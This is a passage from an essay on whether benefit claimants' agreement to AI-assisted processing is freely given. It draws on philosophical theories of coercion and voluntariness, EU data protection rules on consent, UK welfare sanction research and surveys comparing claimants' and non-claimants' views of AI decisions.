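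Current law cannot fully settle what the office owes claimants, because lawmakers could make using the assistant a condition of the benefit. Someone who refused would then lose nothing they were legally entitled to. By the same reasoning, a law requiring claimants to vote for the government would coerce nobody. Whether the state may attach a condition is partly a moral question. Reporting her income helps the office find out whether a claimant qualifies, but her willingness to use a machine has no bearing on how poor she is, so that condition is harder to defend. The office could reply that it has to process claims somehow and cannot provide every channel claimants would like. That seems reasonable if the machine is accurate and a person can correct its mistakes, and much less so if neither is true.

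Even if an office may freely withdraw a benefit, it may not demand just anything in return for it. Kiener describes someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes would be fine, but threatening to report them in order to recruit a participant is blackmail. An office that withdrew a discretionary grant from people who refused to praise the assistant to a newspaper would be doing something similar. Throffers, which combine a threat with an offer, raise the same difficulty about baselines, since the threat is usually to withhold money that someone may or may not be owed.

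### Who closed off the better options

Zimmerman wanted a way to tell whether someone had been coerced without first deciding who owed what to whom. He wrote about workers who must take a bad job or starve. Socialists call this coercion to show that something is wrong with capitalism. If they first had to prove that capitalism was unjust, calling it coercive would add nothing to their argument.

Zimmerman therefore concedes that the slave owner makes a genuine offer, but thinks offers can coerce too. An offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer some other feasible situation to the one she is in, and the person making the offer prevents her from having it. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach, and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job. The owner of the island's only other factory reaches the man first and offers him an equally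 terrible job. Both may be exploiting the man, but Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces him, because the kidnapper took away his chance of a better job on the mainland.

On this view, it matters why Ana's office has no caseworkers. If managers dismissed them to make everyone use the machine, the office resembles the kidnapper. If its budget collapsed and it could afford only the machine, it is closer to the second factory owner. Zimmerman also describes a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil rights and then returns them one at a time as rewards for unpleasant tasks. His subjects welcome each reward, but he is still coercing them. The office would be doing much the same if it abolished caseworkers and then offered appointments with them to claimants who agreed to monthly meetings.

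An encyclopedia entry also called *Coercive Wage Offers* describes an objection from Lawrence Alexander. Capitalists could always give all their capital to their workers, who would certainly prefer that. Because capitalists don't do this, every wage offer would count as coercive, and the word would no longer distinguish some wage offers from others. By the same reasoning, every rule the office made would coerce claimants, because the office could double everyone's benefit.

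Zimmerman can answer that refusing to give people something is different from preventing them from getting it. He says someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and charges outrageous prices coerces the sick, whereas someone who happens to own the last supply after an accident only exploits them. But this distinction is hard to apply to a benefits office. When the office closed its front desk, did it prevent Ana from seeing a caseworker, or only stop providing one? People will probably call it prevention if they think she had a right to a caseworker, but not if they think she was lucky to have one. So applying the distinction still seems to require deciding what the office owes her.

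G. A. Cohen argued that each member of a group can be free to leave a situation even when the members are not free to leave it together. Suppose the office keeps one caseworker, who can handle 10 of its 100 claimants, and only six have asked for her. Any one of the other 94 could switch from the machine to her, but only four of them could do so in total. Cohen thought workers could be in this position even if there were more ways out of the working class than people trying to leave it.

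The manager could truthfully tell Ana that nobody is making her use the machine, because four places are empty, but he could not truthfully say this to all 94. The limit on places is a reason to complain if each claimant is owed a human decision, since the office could then defend itself to any of them only because so few of the others had asked. Such limits are not always a reason to complain, because the passengers on a full train cannot all have window seats either.

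### Agreeing because there is nothing else

Serena Olsaretti counts a choice as non-voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, even if nobody closed off the alternatives. She judges what is acceptable by an objective standard, such as wellbeing. Otherwise, someone who considered champagne the only acceptable drink could claim that he drank it non-voluntarily.

*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) describes two cities that Olsaretti uses to distinguish being free to leave from staying voluntarily. Daisy wants to leave her city and is free to, since nobody is stopping her. But she would die in the surrounding desert, so she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy is not free to leave her city because it has a fence that nobody can get through, but she stays voluntarily because she likes living there.

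So a lack of alternatives doesn't by itself make Ana's agreement non-voluntary. If she ticks the box only to keep her £800, her agreement is non-voluntary, like Daisy's choice, but a claimant who ticks it because he likes the machine agrees voluntarily, like Wendy. The office cannot tell the two ticks apart. Many claimants will have both reasons, and Colburn would count their choices as voluntary if liking the machine would have been enough on its own.

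Colburn mostly accepts Olsaretti's definition but makes two changes. The first is that whether a choice is voluntary depends on what people believe about their options. Suppose a bank manager opens the safe because a robber is pointing a gun at her, and she doesn't know the gun is empty. She acts non-voluntarily, although she could safely have refused. A second manager wrongly believes the robber's gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, although she would have been shot if she had refused. If Ana's office kept a telephone line for people who object to the machine but didn't mention it in the letter, her tick could be non-voluntary even though she had an alternative.

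Colburn also changes how Olsaretti's definition treats moral reasons. Suppose a strong swimmer sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond. Walking on would be unacceptable, so the definition, taken literally, implies that he rescues the baby non-voluntarily. Colburn thinks the swimmer would then deserve no praise. Colburn therefore counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person choosing, or someone whose wellbeing that person treats as their own.

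Colburn accepts an awkward consequence of this version. Because he would otherwise starve, Carlos takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides, so he takes it non-voluntarily. But if he could also do safe work growing coca for the drug trade, and turned it down on moral grounds, then on Colburn's version he would take the farm job voluntarily. Colburn adds that there may still be other reasons to improve Carlos's working conditions.

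In her reply, also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti (2008) accepts the point about beliefs but asks whether every kind of belief should count. She rejects the restriction to personal harm and thinks the moral character of someone's options can affect whether they choose voluntarily.

Olsaretti's view seems more convincing in Ana's case. Suppose Ana's brother offers her a comfortable job selling stolen phones, and she refuses because it is wrong. On Colburn's version, his offer makes her agreement with the office voluntary. It would be odd if the office could defend its letter by pointing to an offer of criminal work. Colburn could reply that a voluntary agreement may still be unfair, but then showing that Ana agreed voluntarily would be a weaker defense of the letter.

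### The robber and the bystander

It is sometimes right to act on choices people make under pressure. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* compares a cancer patient, who can have an unpleasant treatment or let the cancer grow, with someone who must give a kidney to an assailant's sister or be killed by the assailant. Neither has a decent alternative. But doctors can rely on the cancer patient's consent because the lack of options comes from bad luck, rather than from another person's coercion as in the kidney case.

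Consent also differs from preference. Preferring something means ranking it above other options, but consenting to it changes what other people are allowed to do, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate. People under threat can have clear preferences without giving valid consent. A woman facing a robber prefers handing over her wallet to being shot. As Zimmerman observes, a robbery victim does what she most wants to do in the circumstances, though she doesn't want to be in those circumstances.

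Suppose a robber demands a woman's wallet, which is in a coat across the room. A bystander may fetch it and give it to the robber, because that is what she wants him to do. If the police catch the robber, he cannot defend himself by truthfully saying that she preferred to give it to him, because the wallet is still hers.

Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, works out what people in the bystander's position may do. He sets aside legitimate threats and threats that a person could reasonably resist, such as "Your money or I mock you!" An example of a legitimate threat is a woman telling her idle boyfriend to pay some rent or she will leave him. He may have no bearable alternative, but the rent he pays is rightfully hers.

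Millum thinks a threat makes someone's consent invalid if it is illegitimate and powerful enough to control her decision, even if the person who receives the consent had nothing to do with the threat. In one of his cases, a man forces a woman to give $500 to an innocent stranger, who puts it in his mattress. When she escapes and asks for the money back, the stranger ought to return it.

But it is sometimes acceptable to act on a person's request even when their consent is invalid. In another case, a man will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist cannot stop him, and she asks the tattooist to go ahead. Millum thinks the tattooist may do so. The test is whether going ahead is a reasonable joint decision, one that two people could reach if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own.

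In one example, a third party will beat a woman unless she sells her bicycle for $100. The buyer needs a bicycle to get to work and can't afford to give money away. She would most like him to give her the $100, then to sell him the bicycle, and least of all to be beaten. He would most like to buy the bicycle, then to walk away, and least of all to give her the money. She can't reasonably ask him for the gift, and he can't reasonably ask her to take the beating, so they should settle on the sale. If he could easily spare the $100, buying the bicycle would be taking advantage of her.

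Other philosophers think some consent given under a third party's coercion is valid. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that it is valid if the victim's options include everything the recipient of her consent has a duty to offer and no autonomy-reducing options he has a duty not to offer. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, discusses a man under threat who hires a bodyguard. The man owes the bodyguard his fee, and once he has paid it, the bodyguard owns the money. Millum could answer that the threat doesn't control this decision, because nobody demanded that the man hire a bodyguard. *Consenting Under Coercion* argues that such consent can be partly valid. Whether the consent counts as valid matters if the victim later wants her money back. When the recipient is deciding whether to act on the consent, Millum and Gerver both focus on what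 else he could have offered.

### Who is using the AI system

What Ana's agreement justifies can therefore depend on who deploys the AI system, even if the system is the same. Suppose the benefits office runs it and owes her the money whether or not she accepts the machine. Like the robber, the office cannot use her tick to justify the condition, but it can still follow her preference among the options it offers and give her the fast decision. If the condition is legitimate, however, the office is more like the woman who asks her boyfriend for rent, and Ana's agreement counts even though she could hardly refuse.

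An independent adviser, such as a charity's AI system that fills in forms for claimants, is closer to the tattooist. If Ana wants the system to tick the box, it may do so, even if the office had no right to ask. Under Millum's test, the charity must first look for something she would like better, such as the unadvertised telephone line. If the charity later reported to the government that 5,000 of its users had agreed to automated decisions, it would be presenting forced agreement as support.

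A company that did not cause Ana's need may also deal with her, but its prices matter. Suppose an AI appeals service can recover £1,000 that the office underpaid her. The work costs the company £50, and Ana can't do it herself. If the company charges £950, she gains £50 and it gains £900. She would agree, since £50 is better than nothing. Zimmerman cites Daniel Lyons, who thinks that taking nearly all the gain like this forces the other person into a hard bargain. Zimmerman would call it exploitation rather than coercion, because the company didn't put Ana in this position. Joel Feinberg would judge the company more harshly. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a poor woman's child to have life-saving treatment only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg considers this coercive even though the millionaire didn't make the child ill.

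If Ana and the company each took the other's interests as seriously as their own, they would not agree on a price of £950, though they might agree on £100. The company that supplies the office's assistant may also have had nothing to do with Ana's poverty. But if it persuaded the office to sign a contract that penalised the office for hiring caseworkers, it would have helped remove her better option, and Zimmerman's comparison with the kidnapper would apply to it too.

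### Consent in data protection law

European law already discounts some agreements of this kind. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one such basis, but only if it is freely given. Recital 43, in the regulation's explanatory introduction, rules out consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, "in particular where the controller is a public authority". The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data.

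A benefits office should therefore usually rely on another basis, such as a task that the law assigns to it. This doesn't give Ana a veto, but the office must show why it needs her data, and it can't do that by pointing to the box she ticked.

The law applies similar reasoning to private companies. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, concluded that large online platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if users can only choose between paying a fee and accepting advertising based on tracking their behaviour (*Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay*, 2024). The EDPB said platforms should consider adding a free version without such advertising, for example one that shows the same advertisements to everyone.

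Under the opinion, regulators should consider whether refusing would harm the user, how much power the platform has, whether it demands consent for something the service doesn't need, and whether users can agree to one purpose without accepting the rest. The platform's power depends on its position in the market and on how much people rely on it, so a platform can be powerful without dominating its market. The most important question is whether users feel they have no realistic alternative, as parents might if a school group organises everything on one site.

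The EDPB says that avoiding a platform is not a practical option for some people, even though platforms can object that nobody has to use them. It adds that consent is not freely given just because another company offers a similar service. It is particularly wary of platforms that attract people with a free service, then ask them to consent or pay once they rely on it. Nozick's expected baseline would lead to the same conclusion, because those users had grown used to paying nothing.

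But the EDPB did not ban the model. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice had held that people who refuse consent must be able to use an equivalent version, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The EDPB accepts that a fee can be lawful but warns against making data protection a luxury for the well-off. A fee of €10 a month may deny Ana a free choice even if a lawyer could easily pay it, which is a good reason to assess a fee by its effect on the people who can least afford it.

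The rules have developed slowly since then. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* reported that the EDPB had promised wider guidelines on consent or pay, but in June 2026 the EDPB's *Consent* page still listed only the 2024 opinion on the subject. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which cover systems that recommend content on online platforms. Under these guidelines, platforms should present the versions with and without profiling as equals, without nudging people towards profiling. While someone uses the version without profiling, the platform should stop collecting data to profile them.

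In October 2025, the EDPB and the European Commission published draft guidelines on gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, gatekeepers would need separate consent to combine a user's data from different services, including for training AI. In May 2026, a Commission spokesperson expected the final version by the end of the year (Agence Europe, *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR*, 2026).

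The EDPB's opinion includes a test that would suit a benefits office, though none of these guidelines was written for one. Where there is a clear imbalance of power, an organisation can rely on consent only in exceptional circumstances, and only if it can prove that refusing has no adverse consequences. Suppose Ana's office wants her permission to train the assistant on her conversations. If it puts the request on the screen where she claims her £800, it will struggle to prove that she could refuse without adverse consequences. It would have a better chance if it asked after paying her, made saying no as easy as saying yes, and kept her answer from everyone who handles her claim.

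## What benefit claimants say about conditions they cannot refuse

British claimants already have to accept terms much like those in Ana's letter. To receive Universal Credit, they must agree to a claimant commitment, which lists what they will do in return, such as looking for work. Dwyer's *Final Findings Report* (2018) quotes one man describing his options as "agree to this or bugger off, you're not getting money". Researchers have questioned thousands of people in his position, so welfare conditionality, which makes benefits depend on required behaviour, is probably the best-documented case of people judging a service they cannot leave. Many support the rules, including some whom the rules have badly hurt.

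### How conditions and sanctions work

Claimants who have to look for work deal with a work coach, an adviser at a state jobcentre. The Department for Work and Pensions normally expects them to search for 35 hours a week, though a coach can ask for less if someone is ill or looks after a relative. Other claimants only have to attend meetings or prepare for work. In May 2023, more than half of the 5.9 million people on Universal Credit had none of these duties, according to official figures cited in *Benefits Conditionality in the United Kingdom* (Geiger, Scullion and colleagues, 2025).

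The DWP can sanction claimants who break their commitment without a good reason, and nearly all sanctions follow missed appointments. *Tips on managing Universal Credit* (2026), a local advice leaflet, urges people to warn their coach before missing an appointment and to explain themselves straight away if something goes wrong. In Geiger and colleagues' survey, about a quarter of the claimants who had to attend meetings had missed one in the past year, and two-thirds of those said they had avoided a sanction by quickly giving a reason.

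Households that cannot meet their most essential needs after a sanction can apply for hardship payments, according to a government answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The DWP can later take this money back.

The rules remain controversial. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Four principles for fair conditionality in the benefit system* (2026) notes that concern about the cost of welfare comes from across the political spectrum. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming 'vulnerable' claimants* (2026) reports a union's warning that understaffing was exposing vulnerable people to inappropriate sanctions.

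### Whether benefits should have conditions

Molander and Torsvik, who rejected the paternalist case for compulsory programmes, left open whether fairness to taxpayers might justify them. The political theorist Stuart White bases an argument of this kind on reciprocity. In *Taking responsibility*, White and Cooke (2007) describe a just society as one in which everyone who can contribute does so. They argue that unconditional benefits would let some people live off others' work while doing none themselves.

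But White and Cooke point out that slaves owe no work to the society that enslaves them, so whether people have a duty to contribute depends on how society treats them. In the version of this view they favour, equally able and motivated people must have the same chance of a good job whatever their background, and pay must be fair. Everyone who can contribute must do so, which could include people living on inherited wealth, and unpaid care must count as a contribution. They judged that Britain did not fully meet these conditions.

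Suppose a lone parent looks after a three-year-old all day while her neighbour lives on inherited shares. Neither has a paid job, but the state can threaten only the parent's income. White would not necessarily abolish the parent's work requirement. According to the For Work / Against Work summary of his book *The Civic Minimum* (2003), he would combine work-related benefits with policies to prevent poverty, create opportunities for meaningful work and reduce inherited advantage.

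The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who is more critical, argues that reciprocity cannot explain why only means-tested benefits should carry work requirements, or why caring for dependants should not satisfy them. She also rejects the idea that requirements teach people to value work, because claimants' main difficulty is finding a steady job that supports a family and leaves time to care for it. She would presume that claimants will work for pay, let them rebut this, and give them more generous help.

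*Unconditional welfare benefits and the principle of reciprocity* questions White's starting point, arguing that what people owe one another in return depends on which theory of distributive justice is correct, so reciprocity alone does not establish a duty to work.

Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick (2023), in *Advancing Value Pluralist Approaches to Social Policy Controversies*, doubt that any single value can settle the dispute. They compare six perspectives, based on rights, overall welfare, a fair contract, community, paternalism and social justice. They think a policy is easiest to defend when people can support it for several of these reasons. Much then depends on facts, so someone who defends sanctions as good for claimants, for instance, has to show that claimants benefit.

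The evidence Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick review is mixed on employment, with some studies finding that conditions get more people into work and others finding no effect or only a brief one. Researchers have also linked harsh sanctions in Britain and the United States to debt, homelessness and poor health. Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick conclude that the harshest sanctions fail by the standards of most of the six views, with the possible exception of a form of communitarianism that puts enforcing shared rules above all else. Milder conditions, such as those in Sweden, where claimants first received a warning and then lost five days' benefit, might win broad support if they demonstrably helped people. Only those who regard benefits as an unconditional right would have to object whatever the results.

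### Five years of interviews

Claimants know a lot about the facts in this dispute, especially how sanctions affect households. The Welfare Conditionality Project, which ran at six British universities from 2013 to 2018, interviewed 481 people in England and Scotland, including jobseekers, disabled people, lone parents, migrants, homeless people and social tenants. The researchers interviewed 339 of them a second time and 262 a third time, about a year apart, for a total of 1,082 interviews.

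Dwyer reports that 241 of the 339 people interviewed more than once had no lasting change in their employment, while 62 saw their employment improve. Many moved between short, badly paid jobs and unemployment. The few who made steady progress usually credited personal help. The jobcentre had sent one refugee on an English course although she was already fluent. She later found full-time work through an adviser who took an interest in her.

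Almost none of the claimants interviewed thought a sanction had helped them find work. The main exception was a man who lost benefit because he had no hospital note after a suicide attempt. At his first interview he complained that jobcentres did not help people into work, but at his third he said the sanction had given him the push he needed. He may be right, but his later gratitude does not make the sanction fair.

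Far more people described debt, cold homes, worsening depression and food banks. At the time, a Universal Credit sanction could last up to three years. A man the report calls Harry, who had depression, lost six months' benefit for missing appointments, fell behind on his rent and slept rough. Two years later he was homeless again and had stopped claiming, even though he had no good alternative, because £70 a week was not worth the stress.

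These interviews are better evidence of hardship than of how conditions affect employment. The study had no comparison group without conditions, and some of the 339 people interviewed were included because of their housing or criminal record, not because they were looking for work. The DWP also refused to let jobcentre staff join the focus groups. Finland's basic income experiment, which had a control group, is better evidence on employment.

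Most of the people interviewed nevertheless thought it right to link benefits to responsibilities. They complained about how jobcentres did it, and about extending the rules to disabled people, parents of young children and people already in low-paid work.

### Sanctions for other people

Fletcher and Redman (2023), in *The sanctions are good for some people*, looked more closely at the first interviews with 64 of the project's jobseekers. Just over half had received at least one sanction, yet almost all of the 64 supported sanctions in principle.

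A 28-year-old in London lost his job after a long illness, and later lost a month's benefit for missing an appointment. He believed that jobcentres had targets for sanctions and punished many people who were genuinely trying. He still thought sanctions were necessary for people who were happy to claim and do nothing, and mentioned *Benefits Street*, a television programme about people on benefits.

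Interviewees usually wanted sanctions for other people, such as the lazy, cheats and sometimes migrants. Hardly anyone admitted to being lazy or a cheat. An Edinburgh woman who had received a sanction herself called compulsory unpaid work "slave labour", but supported sanctions because she thought many people knew how to get round the system.

Fletcher and Redman offer a Marxist explanation, in which politicians and the media have persuaded claimants to blame each other for hardship that government policy causes. They think the message works partly because claimants want to distance themselves from a despised group. The message also fits some of what claimants see, since people in poor areas are more likely to know someone who works cash in hand while claiming. Some claimants do commit fraud, but in the figures Fletcher and Redman cite, it never exceeded 1.2 per cent of spending on unemployment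 benefits between 2005 and 2018.

Claimants can consistently think that cheats should lose their benefits and that the jobcentre was wrong to treat them as cheats, so their support for a system that harms them is only an apparent contradiction. An official could accurately report that these claimants support sanctions, but would mislead readers by presenting this as approval of the conditions they themselves face, because the claimants approved of a rule for people they considered unlike themselves.

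### Satisfied in general, unhappy in particular

Interviews cannot show how common such views are. Geiger and colleagues surveyed 3,801 claimants in May and June 2022 through the polling company YouGov. About 64 per cent said they had no work-related requirements, and only 9 per cent said they had to apply for jobs.

The questions about fairness went to about 220 people on Universal Credit who had to meet some conditions and had a health problem or caring responsibility. Forty-five per cent agreed that what their advisers asked of them was reasonable, 25 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral or did not know.

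The result depended on the wording, though. When the survey asked whether advisers took into account everything claimants had told them, 52 per cent said yes, 26 per cent said no, and 22 per cent were neutral or unsure. Another question listed particular failings, such as telling people to take jobs they could not do. In response, 48 per cent said their adviser took everything into account, 52 per cent (twice the earlier share) said the adviser did not, and none were undecided.

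Geiger and colleagues cite official surveys that show a similar pattern. In one, more than 80 per cent of claimants were satisfied overall, and in another, more than 90 per cent of those on Universal Credit thought staff treated them fairly. In a third, only 54 per cent said their commitment took account of their circumstances, and 63 per cent thought they could achieve what it required. The surveys covered different years, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

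### Why they might say so

Vague questions probably explain much of that gap. A claimant can be pleased with polite staff and prompt payments and still think her coach ignores her bad back. The best evidence for this is that complaints doubled in Geiger and colleagues' survey, although a list of failings may also prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have considered trivial. The survey had only 220 people, so each percentage could also be off by about eight points.

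Support for sanctions needs a different explanation, and the simplest is that claimants believe in reciprocity. White and Cooke cite a study in which 78 per cent of people thought it right to make unemployment benefit conditional on steps towards work. If claimants largely agree with people who do not depend on the jobcentre, their dependence may do little to explain their support. The Edinburgh woman also strongly objected to unpaid work, so she was not simply approving of whatever the government did.

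Adaptation explains the interviews less well. People who had adapted should accept their own conditions, but these claimants mostly criticised their own treatment and supported sanctions for others. Fletcher and Redman found that a minority, mainly men in their fifties, had turned against sanctions after receiving one. A Bristol man who had been claiming since 2006 lost his benefit because he had not recorded a job application on the right website, and had to use a food bank. He now thought no sanction could be justified.

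Geiger and colleagues' data do not show claimants getting used to conditions. Among claimants with no current requirements, those who had claimed for one to two years were more likely than recent claimants to say that having to look for work had harmed their mental health. Those who had claimed since before the pandemic were no less likely than recent claimants to say so. This evidence is indirect because the survey did not track the same people's opinions over time. Adaptation might still raise general satisfaction scores if people who have learned to expect rudeness are pleased by ordinary politeness.

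A sincere belief in reciprocity is harder to separate from a wish to escape stigma. A claimant who thinks he is keeping his side of the bargain would want sanctions only for people who don't keep theirs, whether or not he is ashamed of claiming. But some interviewees singled out young men and migrants, and being young or foreign doesn't break a duty of reciprocity. Stigma or ordinary prejudice seems to have influenced whom they suspected.

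The last possibility is what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, in which people misstate their views under social pressure. Fear of the DWP is unlikely to explain the support for sanctions in the university interviews. The researchers promised anonymity and met people in homes, cafés and charity offices. Participants freely criticised their jobcentres, and a few admitted to dealing drugs or burgling businesses, so they probably would not have hidden a dislike of sanctions.

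The surveys also suggest that fear does not have a large effect on claimants' answers. If it did, people should sound happier when the government asks. In Geiger and colleagues' survey, 52 per cent of respondents said advisers took everything into account, and 54 per cent gave a similar answer about their commitments in the official survey. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the official survey was not limited to people with health problems or caring duties.

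Fear does affect what people tell the jobcentre. One man in Fletcher and Redman's study applied for jobs he knew he would not get, "just to cover myself". In Geiger and colleagues' survey, 11 per cent of respondents with health problems or caring duties had not told their coach about all of them because they felt uncomfortable describing them in the online journal that coaches read. Ana's feedback form is more like that journal than a conversation with a university researcher.

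People can also misstate their preferences to avoid looking bad. A claimant might praise sanctions so that the interviewer does not think he is a scrounger. This is preference falsification if he does not mean it, and promising to keep his name from the DWP would not prevent it. He is sincere, though, if he has come to believe what he says, even if shame contributed to the belief.

### Surveys that could tell the difference

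An independent body could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time and randomly assigning claimants to the different versions. The test for adaptation is an exception because it requires following the same people over time.

| Possible explanation | What the survey would change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the DWP | Half get the questions from the DWP, half from a university | The university hears more criticism |
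| Wish to look respectable | Half answer an interviewer, half answer privately | Support for sanctions falls in private |
| Distancing from stigma | Everyone reads about the same missed appointment, but the claimant's age or nationality varies | People are harsher towards claimants from groups they look down on |
| Sincere belief in reciprocity | The claimant stays the same, but the reason for missing the appointment varies | People excuse illness and punish laziness, whoever the claimant is |
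| Adaptation | The survey asks the same people about their own conditions every six months | They object less over time, although the conditions have not changed |
| Vague questions | Half get a general question, half get a list of specific problems | The list produces many more complaints |

Some people will not trust even a university with an answer that could get them into trouble, so researchers can use a list experiment. Half the sample sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I am afraid to complain about my work coach". Everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40 per cent are afraid to complain. If only 25 per cent admit this when asked directly, about 15 per cent are probably hiding it.

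This protection makes the estimate less precise. If people's totals typically vary by about one statement, a survey with 1,000 people in each half has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With only Geiger and colleagues' 220 people split between the halves, the margin would be about 26 points, too wide to be useful.

Better questions would not help if the survey missed the people the system treats worst. Geiger and colleagues warn that their online sample under-represents people with weak English or poor internet access, and that surveys by benefits agencies usually leave out people who have stopped claiming. An agency's satisfaction score could therefore rise when people like Harry stop claiming, because their answers would no longer be counted.

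Charities can reach some of these claimants. *Employment support and conditionality for people facing hardship* (Ellis, Fox and Gloster, 2026) reports on workshops for the food bank charity Trussell, which helped recruit the participants. But people who need food banks have probably had worse experiences than most claimants, so their answers cannot show how common those experiences are. To find that out, an independent body would need to draw a random sample from DWP records, include people who had stopped claiming, and keep the DWP from learning who had answered.

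## Can people outside the situation judge better than those in it?

Anyone who overrules Ana for her own good must believe they judge her situation better than she does. Mill doubted that outsiders usually could. Dong and colleagues tested part of this by asking people who don't claim benefits to guess what claimants think about AI decisions, then comparing the guesses with claimants' answers.

### Guessing what claimants want

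A February 2022 survey covered 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were claiming welfare. Each person read descriptions of 36 AI programs that could handle a benefit application instead of a public servant, who would take eight weeks. The programs were one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more people. Participants rated each program from 0 (a public servant) to 100 (the AI program). About half gave their own view. The rest answered as they thought the other group would, with claimants answering as non-claimants and non-claimants as claimants.

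People giving their own view accepted a rise of about 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide. This gap reached about 13 points for programs that were only slightly faster and made only slightly more mistakes, so fear of mistakes probably wasn't the main reason. But the gap may have shrunk at high error rates simply because nearly everyone then preferred a public servant.

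The wording may explain some of the 5.9 points. Claimants imagined applying for a benefit themselves, while non-claimants imagined someone else in their city applying, and people may take more risks with a stranger's money than with their own. The guesses about claimants avoid this problem, because non-claimants who took a claimant's perspective also imagined applying themselves. These non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8.

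The real gap was only 5.9 points, so both groups had more or less assumed that the other agreed with them. Psychologists call this false consensus. Dong and colleagues, who used the term in the title of their preprint, described this first study as exploratory because they had not registered their predictions in advance.

The second study, in September 2022, had 1,462 participants in the UK, about half of them on Universal Credit. This time, participants earned 3 pence for each guess that came within five points of the other group's average. Claimants were again less willing to let AI decide, by 5.7 points. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, so they allowed for only about a quarter of the real difference. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were 0.9 points too low, which could easily be chance.

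The payment was a weak incentive, since nobody could earn more than 60 pence from it. But non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim soon also did not guess detectably better than the rest. Dong and colleagues cite research suggesting that powerful people struggle to see other people's perspectives, and theories that marginalised people have more reason to learn how the majority thinks. These explanations would fit the British results better than the American ones, in which claimants guessed badly too. Only 95 claimants made guesses in the American study, though, so their average error could plausibly have been anywhere from half a point to nine points.

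The British study was also the one in which mentioning appeals made no significant difference, even though participants who read about them believed claimants could appeal to a public servant. They weren't told how long an appeal would take, so the result doesn't mean appeals are worthless.

All these gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. When the AI program was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average British answer was 45.4, slightly on the human side, with a standard deviation of 28.7 points. If answers to the other questions were about as spread out, a randomly chosen claimant would be more reluctant than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56 times in 100, so knowing just that Ana was a claimant would reveal very little about her view of the machine.

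### When both options are machines

In the third study, in December 2024, Dong and colleagues showed 800 Americans, half of them claimants, 30 pairs of AI programs and asked which program in each pair they preferred. Participants could not choose a public servant, but they were told as a reference point that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30 per cent of applications. The programs cut the wait by up to half and raised the rate of wrongful rejections by up to half, to 45 per cent.

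The table shows how much more or less likely people were to choose a program, in percentage points, compared with one that was no faster or no less accurate than a public servant.

| Feature of the program | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter wait | +1 | +6 |
| 50% shorter wait | +11 | +19 |
| 10% more wrongful rejections | −12 | −11 |
| 50% more wrongful rejections | −58 | −64 |

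Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Large increases in errors also put claimants off slightly less than non-claimants, but the two groups did not detectably differ for increases of 10 or 20 per cent. In their discussion, Dong and colleagues write that claimants were more averse than others to welfare AI programs "and their mistakes". The first two studies support the claim that claimants were more averse to the programs, but the third is evidence against their being more averse to mistakes.

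The lack of a human option can explain some of the change. A claimant who distrusts all AI programs equally can't express this by choosing between two of them, so the reluctance found in the earlier studies would disappear from the results even if it were just as strong. But this doesn't explain why claimants cared less about speed. Careless choosing by claimants who disliked both programs doesn't fit the results either, because it should have reduced the influence of speed and errors in similar proportions. Claimants gave speed 51 per cent less weight than non-claimants did, but errors only 9 per cent less.

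The speed gap also depends on the point of comparison. More than half of it already appeared when the wait was 10 per cent shorter, a change that non-claimants liked and claimants barely responded to. Increasing the reduction from 10 to 50 per cent added 13 points for non-claimants and 10 for claimants, a difference of only 3 points.

The design can't isolate the cause because the third study also used different people more than two years later, gave the time saved as a percentage instead of in weeks, and asked for choices instead of ratings. A cleaner test would randomly split claimants into two groups, show both the same pairs of programs, and let one group choose a public servant instead. If claimants in that group cared more about speed when they did choose between programs, the lack of a human option would be a likely cause.

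The guesses were less lopsided this time. Non-claimants overestimated the weight claimants gave to speed by 8.2 points and to accuracy by 4.9. Claimants made no significant error about the weight non-claimants gave to speed, but underestimated the weight they gave to accuracy by 8.0 points. Dong and colleagues count this as further evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. The evidence seems weak, since the two groups' largest errors were almost equal and only the British study shows the pattern clearly.

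### Claimants disagree with each other

An office could ask claimants what they prefer instead of guessing. *Trade-offs in Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit* (Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues, 2025) reports a YouGov survey that put two choices to 2,093 current or former claimants. In one, which is close to Ana's, participants imagined reporting a change in their circumstances and chose between an answer within 24 hours, with a "moderate" chance of a payment error, and an answer after a month, with a "very low" chance. They preferred the slower, more accurate process by 56 per cent to 44.

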